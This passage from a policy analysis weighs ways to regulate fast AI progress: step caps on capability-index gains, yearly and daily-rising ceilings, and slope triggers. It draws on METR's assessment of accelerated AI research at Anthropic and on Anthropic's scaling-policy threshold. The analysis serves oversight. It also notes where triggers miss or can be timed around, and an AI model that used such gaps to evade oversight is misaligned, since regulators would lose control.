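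A cumulative limit would cap the total gain over a longer period, for instance at 20 points above the company's best model of a year earlier. Measurement error is smaller relative to these larger gains. Fable 5 was 19.5 points above Opus 4, Anthropic's best model a year before, with a range of 16.0 to 23.4. The error is about a fifth of that gain, compared with about four-fifths of Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.8.

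But under a yearly limit, the measured gain can depend heavily on the exact release date. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, its best model from a year earlier was the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the yearly gain was 20.7 points and the limit would have blocked the release. Nineteen days later, the comparison would have been with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the gain would have fallen to 13.2 points.

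The legislature could avoid such cliffs with a ceiling that rises a little every day, say by 5/90 of a point. It would have to decide whether companies can save up unused room. If they could save all of it, Meta would have accumulated 20.4 points between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, enough for the 19.5-point jump. Unlimited saving is fair to a company that releases rarely, but it permits the large jumps a step cap is supposed to prevent. Limiting the savings to about 8 points would be a compromise.

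### Watching the slope

A regulator could instead watch the slope, the number of points a company's models gain per year, and act when it rises well above its earlier value. Epoch AI says that the absolute slope of the ECI means nothing by itself but that changes in the slope show faster or slower progress. One clear advantage over a cap in points is that the ratio of a company's new slope to its old one stays the same if the index's points are made twice as large. The ratio still depends on which benchmarks the index uses and on equal steps on the index being equal gains in capability.

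METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applied this approach inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 people there and studied internal figures on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

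The main measurement was the slope of the AECI, which since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

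Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

The public ECI allows a rough comparison, again calculated for this report from the September table. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, and by 22.4 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. Ending the second period twelve days earlier, with Opus 4.8, lowers the ratio to 1.3. Fitting a line through all the models makes the result depend less on the last one, but a few strong releases can still change the recent slope a lot.

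dprkay makes a related point about the AECI chart. Anthropic had introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, above its Opus models. A one-time jump from the larger family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matches the scores quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump alone. But a law that reads a bigger product as a faster pace could trigger in the wrong year.

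The cause is also disputed. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team feels sure the cause was not a quicker rise in the computing power used for training.

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

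The September table fits that timing. Over the two periods in which Anthropic's pace rose from 12.9 to 22.4 points a year, OpenAI's rose only from 15.0 to 16.9. The cause is still uncertain, since Anthropic may also have made better use of AI in its research than OpenAI did. But a company's slope can rise sharply while the industry's barely changes, so a slope rule needs to specify whose slope counts, just as a step cap needs a reference model.

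### Anthropic's own slope threshold

Anthropic already uses the slope as a warning sign. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

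The threshold is a definite number, but whether it had been crossed was still disputed. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

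On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model, while the investor statement covered the company's research as a whole.

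If a company's slope doubles, that triggers the rule, but it isn't obvious which model to hold back. A law that imposes a waiting period would have to specify this, for example by requiring every new record-setting model to wait until the slope falls or the company passes an audit.

A slope trigger is also slow. At 15.5 points a year, three months of doubled pace add about 4 extra points, roughly the size of the error in a single step. Waiting longer gives a more reliable answer but lets more models through. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the test for an acceleration often raised false alarms. The benchmarks also have to stay comparable for the whole period, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A slope trigger also never goes off if progress is fast but steady.

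A step cap with a minimum interval could partly serve the same purpose. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's chart at 29 AECI points a year. If those points are about the size of ECI points, which nobody outside the company can confirm, a limit of 5 points every 90 days would cut that pace by about 30%. The same limit would not have slowed the industry's average pace since April 2024, so it could restrain acceleration without anyone having to determine the cause.
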